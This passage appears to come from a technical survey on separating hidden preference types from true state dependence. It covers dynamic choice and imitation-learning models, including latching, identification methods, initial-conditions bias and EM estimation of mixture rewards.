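### Payments, price cuts and empty shelves

The pooled reward also gives wrong forecasts when a policy changes what people gain from a choice. Suppose a city pays people to visit A, the payment is worth 1 on the scale where σ = 1, and people don't look ahead. The pooled reward includes no preference for A and a moving cost of 1.52. This implies that the share at A will rise from 50% to 83% in the long run, because people attracted by the payment would then be reluctant to leave. The share actually rises to 60%. People who prefer A choose it 96% of the time instead of 90%, and the others choose it 23% of the time instead of 10%.

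If the city pays for one day only, the pooled model predicts that 60% will still be at A the day after, but the true share is 50%. A firm that cuts a price faces the same problem. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, looked for real cases in which something other than taste had made shoppers switch brands. Before a hurricane, Americans stock up on bottled water, and many buy a brand they don't usually buy, probably because shops have run out of their usual one. The study covered 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, with about 15,800 affected households and twice as many comparison households.

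Households' purchases returned to their earlier pattern immediately after the hurricane. If buying a brand made people more likely to buy it again, some households would have stayed with the substitute. Levine and Seiler also used the method of Simonov and colleagues to fit a standard choice model to bottled-water purchases. They found an effect of past purchases, and it implied a response to a stock-out far outside the confidence interval of the hurricane estimate.

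That choice model already allowed households' tastes to vary, so simple pooling can't explain the gap. Levine and Seiler suggest that the model may still have represented tastes too rigidly, or that the price cuts it relied on came with advertising and better shelf space that lasted beyond the sale. Their own test is also limited, because they inferred the stock-outs from jumps in demand and brand switching, and one unusual purchase of water is weak evidence about habits that take many purchases to form. For a firm deciding on a discount, though, the hurricane is the closer comparison, because a discount also causes a temporary switch.

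A forced choice can also have a real effect on later choices. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing many commuters to try new routes. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to show that some of them kept to the new route after the strike. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that people had found better routes. This is true state dependence, since the same commuters would otherwise have stayed on their old routes. The records end on 15 February, so they cover only six working days after the strike.

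### A learner that mistakes its own actions for an expert's

Confusing observed choices with imposed ones does more harm when the model also acts, because its own actions then become part of the history it uses. This can happen in *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions without inferring the reward the expert was pursuing.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where they can't see any. A self-driving car learns from records of their driving that leave out the forecast. In those records, a high speed is good evidence that the road is free of ice. When the car drives itself, it can therefore infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

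The forecast is a *hidden context*, like the correct lever in the five-lever test, and has the same form as a type. A network that learns to predict the expert's next action from the history in effect learns to infer the context, and the expert's earlier actions are reliable evidence of it. When the network acts alone, its first action is a guess. The network then treats that guess as an expert's action and shifts its estimate towards contexts in which an expert would have acted that way. This makes the same action more likely, and each repetition adds more false evidence.

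Swamy and colleagues call the result *latching* and express the error as one extra factor. For a history of the expert's actions, the probability of context *c* is proportional to

P(c) × Πᵢ π(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

where π is the expert's policy. For a history of the learner's own actions, the correct formula leaves out π, because the learner chose those actions without knowing *c*. Only their consequences are evidence.

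Ortega and Braun pointed out the problem in 2010. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduced it to a choice between two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize, so in the records the opened box always contains it. A learner that opens a box at random, but predicts its contents from these records, will predict a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half.

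### When the error lasts

Feedback does not always correct the mistake. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, an expert pulls the best of five levers 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Suppose the learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets nothing. The chance that lever 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but if the learner treats its own pull as the expert's, its estimate rises to 33%. After ten such failures in a row, it would be more than 99% sure that lever 3 is best.

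Ortega and colleagues reported three runs of this kind of learner, each lasting 20 rounds. Two settled on a wrong lever, and one of those pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds even though lever 1 was best. When the learner did not treat its own pulls as evidence, all three runs moved towards lever 1.

Swamy and colleagues' five-lever test, described in the previous section, has the same structure, and we can work out when a learner will get stuck. Let *e* be the share of the expert's pulls that are wrong and *f* the share of feedback that is wrong. Once the learner is almost sure of a wrong lever, it pulls levers as an expert would if that lever were right. In each round, its own pulls then add on average

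(1 − 5e/4) ln(4(1 − e)/e)

to the log odds of the wrong lever against the right one, while the feedback subtracts

(1 − 3e/4)(1 − 2f) ln((1 − f)/f)

If the first amount is larger, the error can last forever. With an expert who is right 60% of the time, this happens when more than about 14% of the feedback is wrong. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, 3% is enough. Better experts make the problem worse because their actions are stronger evidence of the context. The break-even point also explains the sharp boundaries Swamy and colleagues found, where a slight change in either error rate decided whether the learner ever matched the expert.

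The same failure appears in more complex tasks. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert knew and the learner had to work out. Giving an ordinary imitator the last five steps of history made it perform worse. Vuorio and colleagues tested a spacecraft whose controls might be swapped, a robot with a hidden target speed and another with a hidden destination. Ordinary imitation failed in all three even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, so more data would not have helped.

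Robotics researchers still work around the problem. *BPP*, a 2026 paper on robot memory, reports that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, and that adding history often hurts. *Workspace Models* (2026) lists copying previous actions among the known failures of policies that use history. A network can learn to repeat itself even without hidden contexts, because successive actions in the records are similar.

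### Ways to correct the learner

One remedy is to let the learner act during training and ask the expert what they would have done in its place, as the DAgger algorithm does. The learner then sees histories containing its own mistakes, paired with the right responses. Swamy and colleagues proved that such a learner eventually matches the expert's average reward under two main conditions: the history must in time reveal enough about the context, and early mistakes must be recoverable. They proved no such result for learners trained only on recorded demonstrations, whose early errors can hurt their performance for the rest of the episode.

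Experts are not always available to answer questions, so Vuorio and colleagues instead let the learner explore without access to the context, and trained a network to infer the context from how the environment responded. They used this network to label the expert's demonstrations, then trained a policy to imitate the expert given those labels. The policy matched DAgger in two of the three tasks and came close in the third. They also proved that demonstrations alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and including every action in every state infinitely often.

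### A wrong policy or a wrong reward

The hidden variable has the same form in imitation as in reward inference but causes a different error. In reward inference, the error is a wrong estimate of what people want, such as the moving cost that nobody in the two-location example has. Imitation doesn't produce a reward, so the error is in how the policy responds to its own past actions.

In the two-location example, a single reward fitted to everyone would be wrong, but a learner that imitates people using their whole histories would still reproduce the group's behaviour exactly across many runs. It would pick its first location at random, then tend to return to it, and soon behave like someone who prefers A or someone who prefers B. This latching is harmless because the type affects only what people choose, whereas in the lever and ice examples the context also determines which action is right.

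Inferring a reward can help an imitator. Maximum entropy IRL and GAIL compare the learner's own behaviour with the expert's, so they can detect latching. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee extends to both methods if the learner can use its history, but it covers only how well the learner performs and does not ensure that the fitted reward describes any individual. Vuorio and colleagues found that GAIL beat ordinary imitation on the spacecraft task but did worse on both robot tasks.

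### When demonstrations cannot show what to do

A learner that can see each new person's context can still choose wrong actions if the demonstrations it learned from leave that context out. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose there are two types of people, each of whom always goes to the location they prefer, and a learner has to send new people where they want to go. The records show 70% of visits at A, and 70% of the new people are type 1. If the records came from the same mix, type 1 must prefer A. But if the mix may have changed, the records could also have come from a group in which 30% were type 1 and type 1 preferred B. A learner that guesses wrong sends everyone to the location they like less.

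Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that such a failure is possible whenever the context does not affect how actions change the state and there are at least as many contexts as actions. The records are then useless for imitation unless the learner knows more about the mix of contexts or the reward. If the reward is the same in every context, any policy that matches the expert's occupancy is optimal, provided that the demonstrations include every context the learner will meet. This guarantee does not apply when demonstrators want different things, because the reward then depends on the context.

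In a simulated recommender system, the learner's performance fell as the mix of users moved away from the mix in the demonstrations. At the largest shift, it learned a disastrous policy even though it scored well on its own training objective. When Tennenholtz and colleagues also gave the learner the true reward, it could use the same kind of demonstrations to learn better.

### Influences that the expert cannot see either

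Later work adds a second kind of hidden variable, one that the experts don't observe either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Experts set profit margins knowing the season and coming events, which the records omit. The final price also depends on changes in operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. A learner should try to infer the season from past prices, but it should not copy price changes caused by operating costs as if the experts had intended them.

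Shao and colleagues assume that these disturbances add to the expert's action and that a disturbance is unrelated to those more than *k* steps earlier. The history that ends *k* steps ago is then unrelated to the current disturbance but still helps predict the current situation. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. The method looks for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history.

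In the ticket simulation, ordinary imitation scored close to a random policy, and adding history made almost no difference. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage nearly vanished when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because history that old contains little information about the current season. Researchers also usually can't verify *k* from the data. The method only partly solves the older problem. Its target is the expert's average action given a history of the expert's own actions, so a learner acting alone could still treat its own past actions as if they were the expert's.

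*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) relies on knowledge of causes instead. In one test, a simulated robot has to cross a maze in a hidden wind that also disturbs its compass. In the demonstrations, the compass reading helps to predict the expert's turns, but that relationship changes with the wind. Imitators that used every recorded variable almost never reached the goal. Two new algorithms, which drop misleading variables such as the compass and keep a short window of the useful ones, achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average across all the tasks. Two older methods that also drop such variables recovered 84–89% of the expert's performance in a medium-sized maze, but only 13–71% in a large one. To decide which variables to drop, the researchers needed a diagram of what causes what, including where hidden influences act.

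## What data can separate types from true dependence

Three days of records are enough to show that the pooled model in the two-location example is wrong. Among people who were at A yesterday, the chance of being at A today is 0.89 for those who were also at A the day before that, and 0.50 for those who were at B. If everyone were identical and really disliked moving, the chance would be 0.82 for both groups, because where they were before yesterday would make no difference.

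The test needs three observations linked to the same person. Without identities, single state–action pairs show 0.82 after A and 0.18 after B under either explanation, so stripping identities from demonstrations before storing them discards the evidence. Storing a code number for each person is enough to preserve it.

The evidence is weaker when types differ less. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the two groups' chances are 0.54 and 0.50. An analyst would need to follow about 5,000 people for three days to have a good chance of detecting that gap.

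### Other explanations that fail the same test

Data that fail the test can't come from identical people who remember only yesterday, but they don't prove that people have fixed types. The table gives the chance of A today under four explanations.

| Day before yesterday, then yesterday | Fixed types | Identical people, moving cost | Identical people, two-day memory | Drifting types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
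| A, A | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B, B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Three days of records from people with a two-day memory, whose choices truly depend on where they have been, look exactly like those from fixed types. A fourth day would separate the two. With fixed types, the chance of A on the fourth day is 0.90 after A, A, A and 0.82 after B, A, A, while with a two-day memory it is 0.89 in both cases. But a three-day memory could match the four-day records, and a long enough memory can reproduce records of any length, so the analyst has to assume a limit on memory.

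The last column comes from the earlier example in which each person has a one in ten chance of switching their preferred location each night. Temporary circumstances that last several days, such as roadworks near B, would have a similar effect. The order of past days matters in this example, as the two middle rows show, but not with fixed types alone. Order would also matter if people had fixed types and a real moving cost, so an order effect does not distinguish these two cases. The absence of an order effect does not rule out true dependence either, since Pólya's urn has true dependence and no order effect.

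Economists call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. They have found several ways to identify true state dependence, each relying on different assumptions.

### Single spells and recorded characteristics

With one spell per person, an analyst could attribute any fall in the pooled hazard, λ(t)M(t), to either factor. Elbers and Ridder showed in 1982 that a recorded characteristic, *x*, can separate them. A person's hazard is then θλ(t)φ(x), where φ(x) is the effect of *x*. Heckman and Taber review this result in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*.

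Suppose a training course doubles everyone's hazard, and people with and without training have the same mix of types. At the start of the spell, the trained group's exit rate is twice the other's. The trained group then loses its fast leavers sooner, so the ratio falls below two. True duration dependence alone would multiply both groups' hazards by the same λ(t) and leave the ratio at two.

For example, if individual hazards are constant and types follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the untrained group's exit rate is 1/(1 + t) and the trained group's is 2/(1 + 2t). After one month these rates are 0.50 and 0.67. If people were identical and their hazards really fell as 1/(1 + t), the rates would be 0.50 and 1.00. The untrained group's exit rate is the same in both cases, so only a comparison between the groups can distinguish them.

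This argument assumes that the effects of type, time and training multiply each other, that training is unrelated to type, and that the average type is finite. Without the last assumption, the method fails. Suppose the exit rate is 1/(2√t) without training and exactly twice that with training at every duration. These rates could come from identical people whose hazards fall over time and double with training. They could also come from people with constant hazards, if types followed a particular distribution with an infinite mean and training quadrupled each person's hazard.

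We can't establish from any sample that the mean is finite. Heckman and Taber use a model of this kind to show that identification in theory doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, because distributions with finite means can be arbitrarily close to one with an infinite mean. Analysts can exclude such cases by restricting the distribution further, but the estimates may still improve very slowly as the sample grows. In an unfavourable case studied by Ishwaran, precision grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so increasing the sample from a thousand people to a million would halve the error.

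A characteristic that changes during the spell is more informative. Suppose some people's benefits change at a known date and others' don't, for reasons unrelated to their type. Just before that date, both groups have had the same history and contain the same mix of types, so a difference in exit rates just afterwards must be an effect of the change. Honoré proved that, with such a characteristic, we can separate types from true dependence without assuming that the mean type is finite. We must still assume that the hazard has the proportional form, which Alvarez and colleagues rejected for both prices and employment.

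### Two spells per person

Honoré also showed that two spells per person can identify the model with no recorded characteristics at all. The fast and slow leavers, whose monthly chances of leaving are 0.5 and 0.1, show why. Suppose each of them has two spells, and consider two kinds of record:

- the first spell ends in month 1, and the second lasts more than three months
- the first spell lasts more than one month, and the second ends in month 3

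Someone with a constant chance *h* of leaving has probability h(1 − h)³ of producing each record, so the two records are equally common in any mix of types. In this group, about 68 people in 1,000 would have each record. If people were identical and their chances of leaving really fell from 0.300 to 0.243 to 0.194, 128 people in 1,000 would have the first record and 72 the second.

In Honoré's continuous-time version, the analyst needs no assumption about the average type, and the baseline hazard can differ between the first and second spells. The analyst only needs to observe pairs of spells whose combined length fits within the study period.

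But the type must be the same in both spells, which may not be true of a product that alternates between sale and regular prices. The first spell must also have no effect on the second. If a long period of unemployment makes the next one longer, this comparison of records does not isolate the effect of time. Heckman and Taber describe a way to allow for such an effect, but it again requires recorded characteristics and finite means.

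### Records in which the types cancel

Repeated choices allow a similar comparison. Giving each person their own intercept can cause a large error when records are short. Chamberlain instead compared records whose probabilities depend on type in exactly the same way, so the intercepts drop out.

In the logit model, let a person's log odds of choosing A be α after a day at B and α + ρ after a day at A. The intercept α is the person's type and ρ is the true effect of yesterday's location. Call the chances of A in the two cases p₀ and p₁. Now take people who start at A and end at B three days later, with one day at each location in between. Given the start at A, their possible records have these probabilities:

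A, A, B, B: p₁ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₀)

A, B, A, B: (1 − p₁) × p₀ × (1 − p₁)

Dividing the first by the second gives

p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) = exp(ρ)

which doesn't contain α. Among people with one of these two records, the share with A, A, B, B is therefore exp(ρ)/(1 + exp(ρ)), whatever the mix of types. In the two-location example the share is 50%, so the estimate of ρ is correctly zero. If people were identical and had the moving cost of 1.52, ρ would be 3.03 and the share 95%.

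The two records have the same first day, the same last day and the same number of days at A. These three facts are a *sufficient statistic* for the type, which means that once we know them, the rest of the record gives no further information about α. Shin (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, derives such statistics by splitting the probability of a whole record into one factor that contains only the effects of interest and others that contain everything specific to the person.

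The method uses very little of the data. In the two-location example, only about 3% of people have an informative four-day record, counting the mirror images that start at B. Kaiser and Kongsted's estimate for exporting firms, which made no assumptions about types, was imprecise for the same reason.

The sign of ρ does not depend on the logit form, though its exact value does. The two probabilities above differ by (1 − p₁)(p₁ − p₀), so A, A, B, B is the more common record whenever a day at A makes people more likely to choose A, whatever the distribution of the shocks. But the comparison works only if types stay fixed. If they drift as in the table, the share is 74% and the analyst would estimate ρ as 1.06, even though yesterday's location has no effect.

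#### Prices and other changing conditions

If a price or another recorded influence changes from day to day, matching records as above is no longer enough to cancel the intercepts. Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, found conditions under which the analyst can solve this by also using only people for whom these influences were the same, or nearly the same, in certain periods. This discards still more data, and the estimates become precise more slowly than usual as the sample grows.

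Dano, Honoré and Weidner avoid that matching and allow for more than two options in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026). They compare the probability of a person's record of choices with the probability the model would give if the same choices were moved to different dates. Moving the choices doesn't change how often the person chooses each option, so the contribution of their lasting tastes cancels. They use these comparisons to construct quantities that average zero at the true effects of price and past choice, whatever people's tastes are. The method needs at least three periods after the first, and they apply it to households' soft drink purchases.

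Both methods assume that past choices don't affect future prices or other recorded influences, which is often false. A shop may send discounts to customers who have stopped buying, and a worker's savings depend on past work. Shin proved that conditioning on sufficient statistics fails, however long the records are, if such a variable depends on its own last value and the last choice in a way that can differ from person to person. Other methods also need extra restrictions. A standard Markov decision process removes part of the difficulty by assuming that everyone faces the same transition probabilities.

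#### People who look ahead

Looking ahead might seem to ruin the cancellation, because a person's type also affects the value they place on future states. In the two-location example it does not. With taste θ and moving cost *c*, the log odds of A are

θ + β(V(A) − V(B)) ± c

with a plus after a day at A and a minus after a day at B. The values V differ from person to person, but today's choice alone determines tomorrow's state, so the middle term is the same wherever the person was yesterday. It becomes part of the intercept, and ρ is 2c for any discount factor.

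This argument fails if tomorrow's state also depends on something like savings, because type then affects the value of saving differently at different levels of wealth. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* extends the approach to forward-looking people with the two kinds of state dependence described earlier. This extension covers many decisions, such as when to enter a market, change occupation or replace a machine.

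### How many periods are needed for a few types

Another approach, the *finite mixture* model, assumes that there are only a few types and recovers each type's behaviour without specifying in advance what the types are like. According to Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, three periods can be enough in simple cases without true dependence, if a recorded influence takes at least as many values as there are types and affects the types' behaviour differently enough. With true dependence on the last period, they required six periods.

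Economists have often cited the six-period result, but Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in its proof. The proof recovers the types separately in each state but does not show how to match them across states.

The gap matters a great deal for state dependence, because whether we find any depends on how we match types across the two groups. In the two-location example, the method would give 0.9 and 0.1 as the chances of choosing A today among people who were at A yesterday, and the same two chances among people who were at B. If we assign both 0.9s to one type and both 0.1s to the other, nobody's choice depends on yesterday. If we assign each type a 0.9 from one group and a 0.1 from the other, one type strongly tends to stay and the other strongly tends to move.

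Higgins and Jochmans used people's moves between states to link the types, and showed that four periods can be enough to separate types from true dependence. If behaviour depends on the last *p* periods, their method needs 3 + *p* periods. The number of types it can distinguish depends on how much the analyst records. With a single two-way choice, it can distinguish at most two types in four periods and four types in six. Recording a second two-way variable would allow four types in four periods.

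The types must also differ enough, and the first period usually has to provide some information about them. The two-location example meets these conditions, but it would not if a coin toss had decided where everyone spent the first day.

Hu and Shum had already used four periods for a model in which types can change, which would help with the drifting preferences in the table. But their method requires outside information that ranks the types in every state, such as knowing that one type is always more likely to choose A. With two options and two types, this can amount to deciding in advance which type has the stronger state dependence. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends Kasahara and Shimotsu's approach to people who make two kinds of decision at once, such as whether to work and how much to spend. This extension requires more than six observations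 per person.

If there could be any number of types, an analyst can learn much less about them from short records. de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, show that when each person has stable choice probabilities, short records identify only certain averages of them. In the two-location example, three days of records identify the averages of p, p² and p³, which are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365. A group in which 32% always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% toss a coin has the same three averages, so its three-day records would look the same. Yesterday's location has no effect in either group, though, and an analyst can sometimes learn this without knowing the mix of types.

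### Bounds instead of a single answer

Analysts who don't want to assume logit shocks or a few types can estimate the range of state dependence that the data allow. Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, treats a person's last state like a medical treatment. In each period, everyone has two potential outcomes: their employment status if they had been employed last period, and their status if they had not. True state dependence means that these two outcomes differ, but the data show only one of them.

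The data alone can never show whether there is any true dependence. A man who was unemployed in two periods might have been unemployed in the second whatever happened in the first. The same could be true of everyone, in which case there is no true dependence. Torgovitsky showed that the data alone also can never rule out the opposite extreme, in which true dependence explains all the persistence.

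Adding assumptions narrows the range. Torgovitsky applied the method to a survey of American men with a high-school education, covering January 2011 to April 2013. The main assumption was that the distribution of potential outcomes stayed stable over time. Under this assumption, at least 23% of the unemployed men would have had a job if they had been employed in the previous period, and true dependence accounted for at least 30–40% of the persistence in unemployment over four months. Torgovitsky found little evidence of true dependence among employed men.

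These are lower limits, and they don't rely on any particular distribution of types or shocks. The stability assumption is still strong, because falling American unemployment during those years could have directly changed men's potential outcomes.

### Changes that people did not choose

Sending people to A or B at random is a more direct test because, as with the forced day at B, the location doesn't depend on a person's type. The researcher needs only the assigned location and the next choice, not long records or a model of types. Researchers used the same principle with the fictitious job applicants described earlier.

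More often, researchers can change only how likely people are to enter a state. Suppose the city in the earlier example offers its payment for visiting A to randomly chosen people, on one day only. Dividing the payment's effect on visits to A the next day by its effect on visits that day gives an estimate of true dependence. De Paula and Tamer show that when people have stable choice probabilities, the result is a weighted average of individual effects:

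E[Δ × r] / E[r]

where Δ is the effect on a person of having visited A, and *r* is how much the payment raised that person's chance of visiting. The payment raises this chance by 6 percentage points for people who prefer A and by 13 for people who prefer B. About two-thirds of the weight therefore falls on those who prefer B. If yesterday's location affects the two types differently, another incentive could give another answer, with both estimates correct for the people they moved.

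The payment must also affect the next day's choice only through the visit itself. Even a perfect experiment measures the effect of an imposed state, and a person sent to B for a day might not form the attachment they would have formed by choosing to go.

### The first observation already reflects type

Records usually begin after people have been making choices for some time, so the first state in the data is already a result of their types. Econometricians call this the *initial conditions problem*, which Heckman analysed in 1981. Arulampalam and Stewart explain that it arises when a model contains both the past outcome and a person's type, and the two are correlated.

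Suppose records for the two-location example begin on Monday. An analyst allows for types but assumes that half the people at each location that day prefer A, when the true shares are 90% at A and 10% at B. If the records end on Tuesday, the analyst can explain the difference between Tuesday's figures of 0.82 and 0.18 only by true dependence, so allowing for types removes none of the bias. Longer records reduce the error because the first day becomes a smaller part of the evidence, but the error can remain large in practice, as Simonov and colleagues found for brand choice.

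*Simple solutions to the initial conditions problem* (Wooldridge, 2005) proposed letting the distribution of types depend on the first observed state. In the example, the analyst would allow one mix of types for people first seen at A and another for people first seen at B. With a third day of data, the analyst could then find that yesterday's location has no effect. This method is much easier than modelling how people reached their first state, and it works with standard models such as the probit. The analyst still has to choose a form for the relationship between types and the first state, and the wrong form can bias the result.

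Methods that cancel the types avoid this choice because they compare only people who start in the same state. Higgins and Jochmans's method also avoids it by estimating a separate starting distribution for each type.

### When people who leave drop out of the data

Comparing people only with themselves can create a false trend in outcomes linked to leaving, even though it seems to remove every lasting difference between them. Zuchuat raised this objection to the Swedish study of job seekers.

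This comparison, known as a *fixed-effects* regression, is valid only if the unexplained part of a person's outcome is not systematically higher or lower late in their record. An indicator of leaving violates this condition because it is 1 only in a person's last month.

If a researcher follows a large group until everyone has left, and each member has the same constant chance *h* of leaving each month, the regression will wrongly show that chance rising by h² a month. That is 25 percentage points for the fast leavers and 1 for the slow leavers. With equal numbers of both, the estimated rise is about 1.1 points a month. A simple pooled comparison would show a fall, although neither group's chance of leaving changes.

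Zuchuat simulated this problem 10,000 times, each time with 1,000 people followed for up to 15 periods. Each person's chance of leaving fell over time in one version, stayed constant in another, and rose in a third. Ignoring types made the estimated trend too negative in all three. The fixed-effects regression showed a rising chance of leaving in all three, even when the true chance was falling.

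A second simulation imitated the Swiss job-search diaries, with 500 job seekers who at first sent 10.5 applications a month and had a 5% chance of a callback on each. Some callbacks led to jobs, and people who got jobs left the data. The fixed-effects regression recovered the true trend in applications well, because the number of applications has little to do with when people leave. Its estimates for callbacks were far too high.

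Including each person's true type as an ordinary control gave fairly accurate results for every outcome, but researchers do not observe true types in real data. Zuchuat recommends controlling for recorded characteristics when an outcome is closely linked to leaving, although this does not remove unrecorded differences. For leaving itself, comparing two spells per person avoids the problem because it compares whole records and never subtracts a person's average.

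## Estimating types and rewards together

Methods that cancel the types reveal little about what each type wants. To learn that, an analyst has to estimate the types and their rewards together, starting from the probability of each person's whole record. If type k makes up a share wₖ of the demonstrators and follows the policy πₖ, the choices of demonstrator i have probability

Lᵢ = Σₖ wₖ Πₜ πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

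where t numbers the periods and πₖ is the softmax policy for type k's reward. The product of Lᵢ over all demonstrators is the *mixture likelihood*, and the analyst looks for the shares and rewards that make it as large as possible. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, also put each type's transition probabilities inside the product. This is necessary if types differ in how their actions change the state.

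The sum over types must stay outside the product over periods. Suppose the analyst averages over types at every step instead:

Πₜ Σₖ wₖ πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Averaging over types at each step treats each person as drawing a new type every period. The inner sum is then a single policy that depends on the current state, so this model can never fit better than the pooled policy. In the two-location example, the record A, A, A has probability (0.729 + 0.001)/2 = 0.365 under the correct formula, but averaging at each step gives 0.5³ = 0.125. The model that averages at each step would need a moving cost to explain why people return to the same place.

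### Expectation–maximisation

Maximising the mixture likelihood directly is awkward because every type's reward affects every person's Lᵢ. If the analyst knew who belonged to which type, they could simply fit each type separately. The *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm replaces this missing knowledge with probabilities. Given current guesses for the shares and rewards, the probability that person i is of type k is

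qᵢₖ = wₖ Πₜ πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / Lᵢ

The analyst then refits each type's reward to everyone's records, weighting person i's records by qᵢₖ. The new share of type k is the average of qᵢₖ over all demonstrators. The analyst repeats these steps until the estimates settle. If each refit is exact, no round can lower the likelihood.

Someone who prefers A spends three days in a row there with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and someone of the other type does so with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If the two types are equally common, the odds are 729 to 1 that a person with this record prefers A. If the person instead spends two days at A and one at B, in any order, the odds are 9 to 1.

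Those odds use the true probabilities, which an analyst doesn't know at the start. Suppose the analyst has records for 1,000 people in the expected proportions: 365 spend all three days at A, 135 spend two days there, 135 spend one, and 365 spend none. The analyst assumes no moving costs and guesses that one type chooses A with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4.

| Rounds completed | First type's chance of choosing A | Probability that someone with A, A, A is of the first type |
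|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The second type's chance is always one minus the first's, and the shares stay equal. Four rounds are enough to bring the estimates close to the true values, but the analyst never learns for certain who belongs to which type.

### Letting the data choose the distribution of types

The example assumes two types. Estimates can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of types, so Singer and Heckman estimated the distribution itself as a set of separate points, each with its own share. The data determine the number of points, their locations and their shares.

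*Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* (Baker and Melino, 1999) explains how the search for points works. The analyst starts by fitting the model with one type. For each possible extra type, the analyst divides the probability of each person's record under that type by its probability under the current model, then averages these ratios over everyone. An average above 1 means giving the new type a small share would raise the likelihood. The analyst adds the type with the highest average, refits everything and tests again, stopping when no candidate's average exceeds 1.

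In the two-location example, a single type that chooses A half the time gives every three-day record a probability of 1/8. A candidate type that always chooses A gives each of the 365 A, A, A records a probability of 1 and every other record a probability of 0. The average ratio is 0.365 × 8 = 2.92, so the analyst adds this type. Refitting then changes the two types' probabilities of choosing A to 0.9 and 0.1. The model's probability for each record now equals that record's frequency in the data, so the average ratio is 1 for every candidate and the search ends.

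Real samples never match the true probabilities exactly. In data richer than these three-day records, chance patterns can leave some candidate above 1 even when the model already has the right number of types. The procedure will then add a type that doesn't exist.

An estimated set of points is a poor guide to which groups exist. Baker and Melino report that when Singer and Heckman tested the estimator on about a dozen artificial samples, it recovered the main parameters fairly well but the distribution of types unreliably. Those tests also used a restrictive formula for how hazards change over time.

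Conventional methods had found that a person's chance of leaving unemployment falls over time. Many theories of job search predict that it rises, because people accept lower wages the longer they are out of work. When Singer and Heckman applied their estimator to a sample of unemployed workers, their estimates agreed with these theories.

### Using choice frequencies to save computation

Refitting a reward can be slow when people are forward-looking, because each trial reward requires solving the soft Bellman equation, and EM repeats this for every type in every round. Hotz and Miller introduced a shortcut in 1993. Rawat and Rust explain that it first estimates how often people choose each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, these frequencies can be used to calculate each feature's expected future total by solving linear equations once. An ordinary logit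 then estimates the weights. The shortcut loses some precision because errors in the frequencies carry over into the reward.

When types are hidden, an analyst cannot count how often each type chooses each action. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) solves this problem by weighting each person's choices by the type probabilities from EM. The estimated chance that type *k* takes action *a* in state *s* is the weighted number of times people took *a* in *s*, divided by the weighted number of visits to *s*. The analyst updates these estimates in each round, either by recounting with the new weights or by using the fitted model's choice probabilities. The method also allows types to change over time, as in the example of people whose preferred location drifts.

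These weighted counts show how the method removes false state dependence. The three-day records of 1,000 people contain 2,000 pairs of successive days. With the correct type probabilities, the A-preferring type accounts for 900 pairs that begin at A, of which 810 end at A, and 100 pairs that begin at B, of which 90 end at A. Its estimated chance of choosing A is therefore 0.9 in both states, and the fitted moving cost is zero.

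With poor type probabilities, most of the error remains. If the analyst uses the starting guesses of 0.6 and 0.4, the first type's estimated chance of choosing A is 0.87 after a day at A and 0.31 after a day at B. This implies a moving cost of 1.37, not much less than the pooled estimate of 1.52.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with several rewards

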